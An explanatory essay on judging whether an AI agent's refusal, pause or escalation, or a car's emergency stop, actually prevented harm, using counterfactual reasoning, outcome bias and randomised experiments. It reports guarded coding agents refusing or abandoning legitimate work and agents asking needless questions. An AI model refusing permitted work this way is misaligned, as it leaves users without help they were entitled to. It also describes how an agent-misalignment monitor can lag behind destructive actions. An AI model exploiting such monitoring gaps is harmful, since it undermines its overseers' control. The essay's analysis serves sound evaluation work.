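# Judging Whether an AI System's Refusal, Stop or Escalation Was a Success or a Failure

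## Why a log entry does not show whether an intervention helped

Automated systems that act in the world need ways to stop. A coding agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files for a user) can decline a task or ask before going further. An automated car can brake, and a hospital's prescribing software can show a doctor a warning. These are all interventions, meaning acts that halt, block or redirect a course of action. Operators log and count interventions, and would like to know how many helped. The count cannot show this, and an invented case illustrates why.

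A user asks a coding agent to clean up a company's database. The agent finds a table called "customers_old" and pauses to ask the user whether to delete it. The user isn't sure and answers no. If the invoicing program still read the table every night and no backup existed, the pause saved the company's billing records. But if the table was a copy that an engineer had made two years earlier and forgotten, the pause took a minute of the user's time and left some clutter on a disk. In both cases, the log shows the same time, proposed command, request for approval and answer of "no".

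The stakes in the two situations differ greatly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10 on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A delete command can score either 0 or 7, depending on facts about the table that the command does not contain.

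The log lacks the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened in the same situation without the intervention. Someone could check the table, and if the invoicing program depends on it, the case for the pause becomes much stronger. The conclusion that the pause helped is still an inference, because nobody can observe an event that never took place. The agent's account might have lacked permission to delete anything, or a colleague might have had a copy on a laptop. Investigation can improve the inference, and sometimes make it very good.

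### The kinds of intervention and what they leave in a log

| Kind | What happens | What the log usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines a request before acting on it | The request, the reply, sometimes a policy category |
| Abort | The system, or a monitor attached to it, ends a task already under way | An error code, identifiers of the request, the last completed step |
| Escalation | The system passes the decision to a person or a higher authority | The question, the answer, the time between them |
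| Emergency stop | The system brings a machine to a halt at once | The time, the speed or position, sensor readings around the trigger |
| Human takeover | A person interrupts the system or takes the controls | The moment of the change, who started it, sometimes a stated reason |

In automated driving, a disengagement is the end of automated control, whether the driver takes over or the system hands control back. An alert is a milder intervention because it leaves the person free to continue. Proceeding despite an alert or a block is an override. These categories overlap in practice. For example, a coding agent that asks for approval and never gets an answer has escalated and, in effect, aborted.

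Even a detailed software log may not show whether an intervention took effect, let alone whether it helped. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when the agent may have misread its instructions, for instance about sensitive data or destructive changes. The developer's program receives an error code and can retrieve an alert with the identifiers of the request and response, a category of concern, and a reason, which may be empty. One field shows whether the request was "paused", but OpenAI cautions that a positive value means only that the system registered a block, not that execution stopped. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent rather than ahead of it, a deletion may have finished before the stop arrived.

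The form of the stop can also mislead. According to OpenAI's help page for users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, some people can review the monitor's findings and let the conversation continue, but on mobile devices, or under a setting that keeps no data, the conversation may end permanently. An entry marked "ended" therefore doesn't necessarily indicate greater danger than one marked "paused", since the difference may partly reflect the user's device or data setting.

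### Two possible outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians use the potential-outcomes model for this problem. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) traces the model to work by Neyman in 1923. The model gives every event two outcomes from the start, one with the intervention and one without. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if harm follows with the intervention and 0 if no harm follows. Let $Y_0$ be the same for the case without the intervention. The effect of the intervention on that event is $Y_1 - Y_0$, which is −1 if it prevented harm, +1 if it caused harm and 0 if it made no difference. Because each outcome can take two values, there are four types of event.

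| Type of event | $Y_1$ (with) | $Y_0$ (without) | In the database case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 0 | 1 | The table was live and the pause kept it |
| Harm caused | 1 | 0 | The pause left a repair half done and corrupted the data |
| Harm either way | 1 | 1 | Another script deleted the live table an hour later |
| No harm either way | 0 | 0 | The table was an unused copy |

Epidemiologists use the same scheme for people exposed to a possible cause of disease. *Sufficient component cause simulations* (Kezios and Hayes-Larson, 2023) calls the types, in the order of the table above, preventive, causal, doomed and immune. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* credits the scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins.

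If the intervention occurred, an observer can at best learn $Y_1$. If no harm followed, the intervention may have prevented harm, or there may have been no harm to prevent. If harm did follow, the intervention may have caused it, or it may have been coming anyway. So even a perfect record of events can only narrow the table's four types to two. A thousand stops with no harm after them could have prevented a thousand harms or none. The same limit applies when the agent goes ahead. If the deletion destroys live data, a pause might have saved it, or the other script might have deleted it anyway. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) conclude in *Counterfactual Harm* that in medicine, where a patient likewise either gets a treatment or doesn't, evidence of harm in this sense exists only for a population.

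Using the notation also requires deciding how to treat chance, which everyday talk of "preventing harm" leaves vague. A language-model agent may act differently when it faces the same situation twice, so there may be no single fact about what it would have done. Greenland and Robins point out that each fixed outcome can be replaced with a probability. In the database case, to use invented figures, the pause might then lower the risk of data loss from 30% to 2%. The four types become the extreme cases, in which each probability is either 0 or 1.

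The evaluator must also choose which alternative action to compare the stop with. An agent that did not pause to ask could have deleted the table, renamed it, or backed it up and then deleted it. The pause prevented a loss if the alternative was outright deletion, but it may only have wasted time if the agent would have made a backup first. Sawant and Stensrud use a hypothetical example of tuberculosis treatment to show that such comparisons can conflict. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones would look justified at each step, but the result would be worse than no treatment by the same measure. Anyone who claims that a stop prevented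 harm therefore needs to say which alternative action they are comparing it with.

The classification also depends on what counts as harm. If a lost minute counts, the pause over the unused copy moves from "no harm either way" to "harm caused". Which losses to count, and whether a stop that turns out to be needless can still have been right, depend on how one defines success, and several definitions are defensible.

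Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases fall into each of the four types. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, gave a coding agent 100 tasks, each containing one planted difficulty such as an unsafe request or a missing file. They ran every task three times with written guardrails and three times without. Abnormal behaviour, such as acting outside the scope of the task, appeared only without the guardrails in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, under both conditions in 33 and under neither in 23. These groups correspond only roughly to the four types in the table above, because the study counted abnormal behaviour rather than harm. With three runs per condition, some tasks will also have landed in their group by chance, and the reviewers could see which runs had the guardrails. The four groups also leave out the 58 of 300 guarded runs in which the agent refused or abandoned legitimate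 work. The comparison was possible because every run began from a fresh copy of the same code, whereas a deployed agent gets only one attempt at one database.

### What Claude Code's records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much a company can learn from its records without learning whether an intervention helped. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and bases its account of stops on 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Claude grouped the reasons for the stops because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

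The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. It sought approval before acting, as in the database case, in only 11%.

Users interrupted Claude mainly to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Quite a few interruptions did not involve an error. In 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user changed the requirements midway. Counting every interruption as a mistake by the agent would therefore overstate how often it was wrong.

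Users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Full automatic approval of the agent's actions also rose, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic plausibly interprets both increases as a change of method, in which people stop checking each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. The rates also fit two other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, as the company acknowledges, and an agent may go wrong more often when nobody checks each step. The rates don't measure how the interrupted turns would have ended without the interruption.

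Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The product was improving over the same months, and a better agent needs less correction, so the decline does not show that the interventions people stopped making had been unnecessary.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. The warning matters because an agent that asked questions at random points would also ask more of them in longer tasks.

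In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out web tasks for simulated users, who phrased requests in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked concerned something the user had omitted, though the others may still have been useful, since some users want to confirm before anything happens. The researchers could make this count because they had the full task as well as the incomplete request. A company's log doesn't include the full task. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Intervene* that whether an intervention improves the result is a causal question, which requires comparison data and can't be answered from observed runs alone.

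The February figures also describe a product that has since changed. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make automated review the default for new sessions on several of its plans, noting that users approved 97% of permission prompts. With a rate that high, an approval in the older records is weak evidence that a person had judged the action safe.

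### Labels that products attach by default

Companies label these events differently in logs and reports. OpenAI claims very little about them. Its developer guide states that a flag means the agent's actions need review and "does not establish that the user violated a policy" or that the agent went against its instructions. Its help page similarly tells users that a paused or ended conversation "does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake".

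DataRobot sells a platform for running AI models. Its documentation page *Moderation events* states that "All moderation events have a failure event type." Most of the events it lists are faults in the moderation software itself, such as a check that timed out or a setting that didn't load, so "failure" is a fair word for them. But the page also directs operators to this log to find out why the system blocked a request. A manager who counted the failures in the log would not learn whether any block was right.

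A benchmark's scoring rule can count a stop as a failure whether or not stopping was right. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a guardrail model checks each proposed action and sends rejected ones back for revision. If the agent uses up its attempts without an approval, the run ends and counts as unsuccessful. This rule is sensible for counting finished tasks, but it is a poor way to judge the guardrail. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 11.2% of the cases that lost points under such a rule were stops that the user had asked for. In one case, a simulated older user wanted a fixed price confirmed before anything was sent, and the agent stopped before sending the job offer. The checker marked the task as failed, but the user rated the result five out of five.

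The opposite habit is to count a block as a success. Anthropic lists three incidents that its automated review "prevented" inside the company. One was an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs), with deletions queued next that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of chips. That description gives enough detail about the state of the system to show that serious harm was very likely without the block. The same article reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto contained a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The percentage cannot support that claim, because a classifier that blocked one harmless command in every tenth session would produce the same figure.

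*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, has a record template whose possible outcomes include "indeterminate" as well as correct refusal and over-refusal. The pause over "customers_old" should be recorded as indeterminate until someone has checked what depended on the table.

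## What counts as a good intervention

Suppose that someone does check "customers_old" and finds that no program had read it for two years. The pause saved nothing. Yet asking cost a minute, while a wrong deletion could have cost the company its billing records, so many people would still call the pause a good decision. Others would call it a false alarm. The two sides may agree on every fact, because "success" can mean at least four things:

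- The trigger was valid: the condition the system reacted to was really present.
- The intervention was justified: it was the better choice given the information available at the time, whatever followed.
- The intervention was necessary: harm would have occurred without it, and did not occur with it.
- The system carried the intervention out well.

### Cases that pull the four meanings apart

Suppose a car brakes hard because a child is running towards the road. The child stops at the kerb, and would have stopped there even if the car hadn't braked. Braking was unnecessary, but it was justified because nothing the car could observe showed that the child would stop. Whether the trigger was valid depends on how the engineers defined it. It was valid if they defined it as "a child running towards the road", but the same event was a false alarm if they defined it as "a child about to enter the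 road". The operator therefore has to settle the definition before looking at the cases.

Another car brakes for a shadow. As it slows, a cyclist whom its sensors had not detected comes out from behind a van and crosses the spot where the car would have been. The trigger was invalid, but the intervention was necessary. Whether it was justified depends on the information the car had, which did not include the cyclist. Braking was justified if the sensor readings fit a person lying in the road, but it was a mistake if the laser scanner showed a flat, empty road. "Information" here means the evidence the system had, not the conclusion it drew. Otherwise, if a faulty detector reported every shadow as a pedestrian with 90% confidence, every stop it caused would count as justified.

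A third car loses a front sensor on a motorway and stops at once, in its lane, just beyond a bend. Continuing the journey would have been reckless, so the decision to stop was justified. But the car could have driven slowly to a hard shoulder that began 200 metres ahead.

| Event | Trigger valid? | Justified? | Necessary? | Carried out well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a child who stops at the kerb | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
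| Braking for a shadow, which spares an unseen cyclist | No | Depends on the sensor readings | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping in a live lane after a sensor failure | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |

The child and sensor failure cases are successes and the shadow case is a failure if we judge an intervention by whether its trigger was valid. The shadow case becomes the only clear success if we judge the intervention by whether it was necessary.

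Necessity in this sense is all or nothing, so it works poorly when harm comes in degrees. If a car brakes from 50 to 20 kilometres an hour before hitting a pedestrian, the braking isn't "necessary" because the pedestrian is still harmed, but it may have saved their life. In such cases, evaluators need to compare how much harm occurs with and without the intervention.

### When a stop is worth its cost

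Whether a stop is justified depends on how likely harm is and how much is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that a loss of size $L$ follows if the system carries on, and let $c$ be the cost of stopping. Assume for now that stopping always prevents the loss. Carrying on then costs $pL$ on average, and stopping costs $c$ for certain. Stopping is the better choice when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

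If a stop loses 1 unit and the failure it would prevent loses 100, a system should stop when the risk of failure is above 1%. Suppose the risk is 3%. Over 100 such situations, stopping every time loses 100 units, while carrying on every time loses about 300, because about three of the situations end in failure. Stopping therefore saves about 200 units. An auditor who learned the truth about each stop would find that about 97 had interrupted something harmless, but all 100 were the right decision given the 3% risk.

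If stopping prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. Stopping can also create its own danger, and the expected loss from that danger belongs in $c$. Suppose stopping in a live lane carries a 2.5% chance of a collision that also loses 100 units. Then $c$ rises from 1 to 3.5, and the threshold rises to 3.5%. At a risk of 3%, stopping there is the wrong choice, and a hundred such stops lose 50 units on average compared with continuing. A car that can reach the hard shoulder keeps the lower threshold, so a system that can stop more safely should stop at lower levels of risk.

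A set of stops can produce a good total gain even if some of the stops are bad. Suppose the risk is 5.8% in half of the hundred situations and 0.2% in the other half. The average risk is still 3% and the total gain is still 200 units, but the stops in the riskier half gain 240 units and those in the safer half lose 40. A system that could distinguish the two halves should stop only in the riskier one.

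The rule also adds together harms to different people, such as the jolt a passenger feels when the car brakes and the injury a cyclist would suffer in a collision. A company that gives full weight to its customers' time but too little to a stranger's injury will set its threshold for stopping too high, and every missed stop will look reasonable by its own figures.

### Judging by results or by what was known

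Applying the threshold means judging a decision as a bet. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that judging a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". On that view, the car that braked for a shadow gets no credit for the cyclist's escape, and 97 needless stops do not count against a sound rule.

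Only the result matters to the people affected. A cyclist is equally hurt whether the car that hit her followed a sound rule or a foolish one, and a regulator wants fewer injuries rather than better reasoning. This is a good reason to choose the rule that gives the best results over many cases, which is what the threshold is meant to do. It is a much weaker reason to grade each stop by its own result, unless that result is evidence about the rule.

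Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence in two situations. If the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect there were warning signs. And if nobody knows the odds, results help people estimate them for the next decision, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps them estimate how many are red.

Outcomes are most valuable as evidence when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Almost any refusal can be defended afterwards by naming a risk. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, warns that judging by expected value invites people to "cheat" by adjusting their beliefs until the preferred action comes out best. Results are harder to adjust. The remedy is to record the evidence and the estimated risk before anything happens, then test the estimates across many cases. If a system's estimates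 are accurate, about one in 200 of the actions it rated at 0.5% risk and let through should end in a loss. Testing the estimates for actions it stopped requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, so results are a weaker check on excuses for stopping than on excuses for carrying on.

One reason to judge an intervention by what was known at the time is that its outcome depends partly on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise careful drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one hits a child. Most people agree that we should judge others only for what they control, yet most also blame the driver who hit the child more. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree, so the unlucky driver is responsible for more things but is no more blameworthy.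 Similarly, if two copies of the same braking software receive the same sensor readings and only one happens to save a life, the record of what happened should include that difference, but both copies should get the same rating.

Some philosophers explain the extra blame as a response to missing evidence. We rarely know how careful a driver was, so we infer it from the crash. An evaluator who can read the inputs the system received has much less reason to rely on that inference.

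Labels also affect what developers build. If a company scores each needless stop as an error, the rule in the worked example gets 3 out of 100. A team can improve that score by raising the threshold until the stops disappear, at a loss of 200 units per hundred situations. If the company instead counts every stop that isn't followed by harm as a success, a system can get a perfect score by always stopping.

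Tomasik's essay suggests a partial defense of judging by results, using the example of a girl who kills fish quickly to spare them slow suffocation. She botches 1% of the killings and makes those deaths worse. If her reward matched the size of each result, she would still learn to continue, because the average would stay well above zero. By the same scoring, three stops in the worked example gain 99 units each and 97 lose 1 unit each, for an average gain of 2 units per stop. This method requires many cases and knowledge of what would have happened without each stop. At a 3% risk, there is a 40% chance that none of the first 30 stops was necessary, and a team that reviewed only those would conclude that the feature was useless. Tomasik recommends learning from results for small, frequent acts, and judging by expected value when there are few trials and failure would be disastrous. A coding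 agent's permission prompts mostly belong in the first group, and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant belongs in the second.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

People find it hard to keep these standards separate. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The students had all the information the physician had, yet the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of the decision's quality.

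Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. On average, participants rated the importance of considering the outcome above 4 on a five-point scale. Some of the gap therefore reflects a belief that the outcome is part of what makes a decision good. But those who said that outcomes should not count also showed a gap of about 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error.

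Outcome bias can even lead people to favor the worse decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants read about a fellow student who drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switched to a deck that was half red. Red cards won money for both the student and the participant. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards than black, and was a small mistake after a red one. When the student won both times, and so had been wrong to switch, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, and so had been right to switch, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

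One of their findings applies directly to interventions. In gambles with money, participants judged a choice more favorably when they learned that the rejected option would have turned out badly. When an agent stops, the rejected option is carrying on, and evaluators work hard to find out what that would have led to. Learning that "customers_old" was an unused copy will make the pause look worse, even to someone who knows that the agent could not have known this.

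Hindsight bias often accompanies outcome bias but is a separate error. It distorts the estimate of $p$, because people who know what happened think it was more likely all along. In an experiment from *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the actual outcome at 60.7% on average under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions. When the threshold for stopping is 1%, a much smaller shift can change the verdict. An agent was right to carry on if the real risk was 0.5%, but a reviewer who has seen the damage and remembers the risk as 2% will conclude that it should have stopped.

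Hindsight seems to explain much of the extra blame in cases of bad luck. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń found that a harmful outcome made people think harm had been more probable, and so made them more likely to judge that someone had been negligent (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who saw the lucky and unlucky versions side by side tended to blame both agents equally. This suggests that many people hold the information standard on reflection but lose sight of it when they see only one case, as incident reviewers usually do. Nobes et al. (2023) also trace blame mainly to perceived negligence, but leave open whether that perception comes from hindsight bias or reasonable updating. They found that the outcome did affect punishment directly.

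### Harm compared with what?

The threshold compares stopping with carrying on. Other comparisons are possible, and formal definitions of harm force the evaluator to choose one. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure the harm of an action against a default action, such as a placebo in a drug trial or standard practice in a negligence case. If $U$ is how well off the person ends up, the expected harm is

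$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}\big].$$

This formula counts only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default. Expected benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the difference in average well-being. In the worked example, with carrying on as the default, the hundred stops bring a benefit of 297 (three times 99) and a harm of 97, so the net gain is 200. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the size of the harm from the harm rate, which is the share of cases that an action makes worse even though it is better on average. The stops have a high harm rate, 97%, but the average harm is only 0.97 units per stop.

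A net gain should be split into benefit and harm because the net figure leaves out harm to people who would have been fine without the intervention. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first because the second kills one patient in ten who would have lived without it. Similarly, a braking system that prevents 30 crashes and causes 10 has the same net effect as one that prevents 20 and causes none, but ten people who would have driven home safely have a complaint against the first system.

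Sawant and Stensrud would rather leave it out and use an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful only if it lowers average utility compared with the alternative. They point out that nobody can tell in advance which patients a drug will harm, and that average utility cannot produce the circular rankings in their tuberculosis example. But calculating average utility requires numbers for how bad each outcome is, and the choice of numbers can change the result. On one scale in their paper, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. Another scale keeps the outcomes in the same order from worst to best but reverses the ranking of treatments. The threshold $c/L$ has the same weakness, since it is only as accurate as the figures for $c$ and $L$.

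The default matters most when a designer gives harm extra weight, as Richens and colleagues propose. Suppose harm counts three times as much as benefit, and the costs are those in the worked example. If carrying on is the default, the system should stop when the risk exceeds 2.9%. If stopping is the default, it should carry on only when the risk is below 0.34%. The choice of default changes the threshold almost ninefold, even though the facts and values are the same.

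Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that under such a definition the default action can never cause harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Similarly, a company that made "stop when in doubt" its default would never record harm from a needless stop.

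Beckers and colleagues instead define harm relative to a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below that level and worse than what an alternative would have caused. This helps with refusals, where it is often unclear whether the user suffered harm or merely missed a benefit. They use the example of tipping. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, a refusal to help with a tax return might harm a customer who had paid for that service, but not someone who had asked a general chatbot for a favour. Richens and colleagues reply that some harmless actions count as harmful under this definition, and that it is too hard to compute for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that it is hard to compute in general, but expect the models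 needed in practice to be small.

They also describe an emergency in which the verdict depends on which alternatives are considered. An automated car on a highway will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less severely than doing nothing would have. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. His outcome scores 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 for the injury at the fence and 0 for the worse crash. The 30% figure below is invented.

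| Comparison | Bob's outcome under it | Verdict on steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | Benefit of 0.5 |
| A typical driver, who escapes unhurt 30% of the time and otherwise crashes | 0.3 on average | Net benefit of 0.2 on average |
| The best available action, if Bob is right about his driving | 1 | Harm of 0.5 |

The manufacturer will favour the first row, and Bob will favour the last. Beckers and colleagues do not settle this dispute, but they describe a similar one about software that misses a patient's tumour. The family compares the result with what a human would have found, while the hospital compares it only with results possible under its policy of using the software, which is more accurate than humans overall.

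The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to fit a stop function should compare it with doing nothing. Someone deciding whether to replace a driver should compare the system with a typical driver over many trips. Engineers looking for improvements should compare what the system did with the best action it could have identified at the time, because with hindsight there is nearly always something better it could have done. Baron and Hershey note that a bad outcome makes this easier to notice but no more likely to be true.

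Pausing to ask the user about "customers_old" was better than deleting the table at once. But if the agent could have looked up which programs had read the table, asking was the worse choice, because the look-up would have taken seconds and spared the user a question they couldn't answer.

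## What can be inferred from logs and from experiments

Suppose a company reviews a year of its coding agent's logs and finds 100 stops, none followed by harm. The logs would look the same whether all of the stops were necessary or none were, and this would still be true with 100,000 stops.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data of a given kind fit several values of it. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) study one such quantity, the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the action that came before it. For a stop with no harm after it, this is the chance that harm would have followed if the system had carried on. Tian and Pearl show that records of actions and outcomes alone are consistent with any value of this probability from 0 to 1.

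The company's log also covers the times the agent went ahead. Suppose there were 900 of these, and 9 ended in harm, a rate of 1%. From the log, we can infer only that if the agent had never stopped, between 9 and 109 of the 1,000 cases would have ended in harm. We can't apply the 1% rate to the 100 stops and conclude that one of them was necessary, because that assumes the stopped actions were no riskier than the others, and a stop function is meant to pick out the riskier ones.

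### Why cases without an intervention are a poor comparison

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge released that defendant, and judges release the people they consider safe. The observed outcomes therefore come from a group selected by the judges' own decisions.

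An engineer who proposes a stricter guardrail can look up how the actions it would newly stop ended, but one who proposes a looser guardrail has no record of what the newly permitted actions would do. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company with the same problem. It made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When the model rejected an applicant whom an officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record, but when the model approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no record.

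Selective labels also harm the models that a company trains on its logs. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes a model that blocks payments with a high risk score. A year later, engineers train a new model in the same way on fresh data, and it performs much worse. Although fraudsters also adapt, Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model's blocks, which had removed from the data much of the fraud that the new model needed to learn from.

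### Withholding the intervention at random

The most direct remedy is randomised withholding, which means skipping the intervention in a random share of eligible cases to see what happens. Because the selection is random, these cases are on average as risky as the rest. If the company lets the agent proceed in a random sample of the cases where it would have stopped, and 21% of them end in harm, about 21 of the 100 stops were probably necessary.

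The company could also switch off the stop function for a random group of users. Suppose harm then follows 30 of every 1,000 cases in that group. The log shows that 9 harms per 1,000 cases come from actions the agent lets through anyway, so the other 21 must come from the 100 it would have stopped. This calculation requires both the log and the experiment, and it needs many cases. With 1,000 cases in the group without stops, sampling error alone would put the number of necessary stops between about 10 and 32.

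Manapat explains the method with made-up figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold, and Stripe lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 above the threshold, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score too low to be blocked. Therefore, 80% of the payments the model flags are fraudulent, and it catches 89% of all fraudulent payments.

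Here the 80% is the share of blocks that were necessary, because a blocked payment cannot turn into fraud. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that an experiment can determine exactly what share of cases a change makes worse only if cases that look alike all have the same outcome under one of the two options. Blocking meets that condition for fraud. Stripe can be certain about individual payments only when it let them through, since it can see whether a payment was fraudulent and knows that a block would have prevented the loss. For a payment it blocked, it knows only that there is an 80% chance the block was necessary.

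Letting through the same share at every score is wasteful, because the company already knows that most payments with a score near 100 are fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting through many payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 10,000 at the top. Each payment let through then counts as one divided by its probability of getting through. Sampling this way keeps the cost down but makes the estimates unstable. When Stripe plotted its accuracy over a rolling 90 days, the line jumped whenever a single heavily weighted payment entered or left the window.

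The method also requires that one case does not affect another. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat suggests randomising whole checkout sessions instead of single payments. A coding agent that is blocked from deleting the table may likewise look for another way to do it, so an operator who wants to know what the block achieved should follow the session to its end.

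### When withholding is unethical

Withholding blocks is easiest to defend when the possible loss is small, reversible and borne by whoever runs the experiment. Manapat describes a monthly budget, say $10,000, for fraud that a company deliberately lets through. But the business that sold the goods usually bears the loss from a disputed payment, so a company that withholds blocks should cover that loss.

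Withholding an intervention is unethical when doing so could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk. For example, no experiment could justify disabling a car's emergency brake for one pedestrian in twenty. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes a less extreme case. If a social network randomly exempted some users from moderation, posts that could hurt others would stay up, and malicious users might exploit the exemption.

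Instead of removing stops at random, an operator can sometimes add them to a random share of actions that fall just below the threshold. The harm is mostly needless pauses, but the results apply only to those milder cases.

Another option is to randomise whether a person sees the advice and leave the decision to them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A judge there decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must post cash bail. In a random share of hearings, the judge saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation. Court records show when someone released on a signature then commits a crime, but not when someone required to post cash would have stayed out of trouble without it.

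We can measure the difference in these needless demands between the two groups, even though nobody can count them in either group. Suppose that $q$ of every 100 arrested people would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. The value of $q$ is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. If judges without the formula release 60 such people, they demand cash needlessly from $q - 60$. If judges with the formula release 67, they demand it needlessly from $q - 67$. Whatever $q$ is, there are seven fewer needless demands per 100 arrested people with the formula. This works only if showing judges the formula affects defendants solely through the judges' decisions.

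In the real trial, the recommendations did not measurably change the judges' error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the formula would have done alone. They could only give a range, because in 9.4% of the hearings without the formula's advice, the judge demanded cash where the formula would have accepted a signature, and how those people would have behaved after a signature release is unknown. The range was still narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have made more errors than the judges when predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

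A company could compare two guardrails in the same way, by assigning each to a random half of its sessions. It would learn which one causes fewer needless stops, but not how many either one causes.

### Cases just above and just below a threshold

Many systems intervene when a score crosses a fixed threshold. If a system sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 65, patients who score 64 and 66 may hardly differ in health, but only the one who scores 66 sets off the alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and it doesn't require anyone to deliberately withhold alerts.

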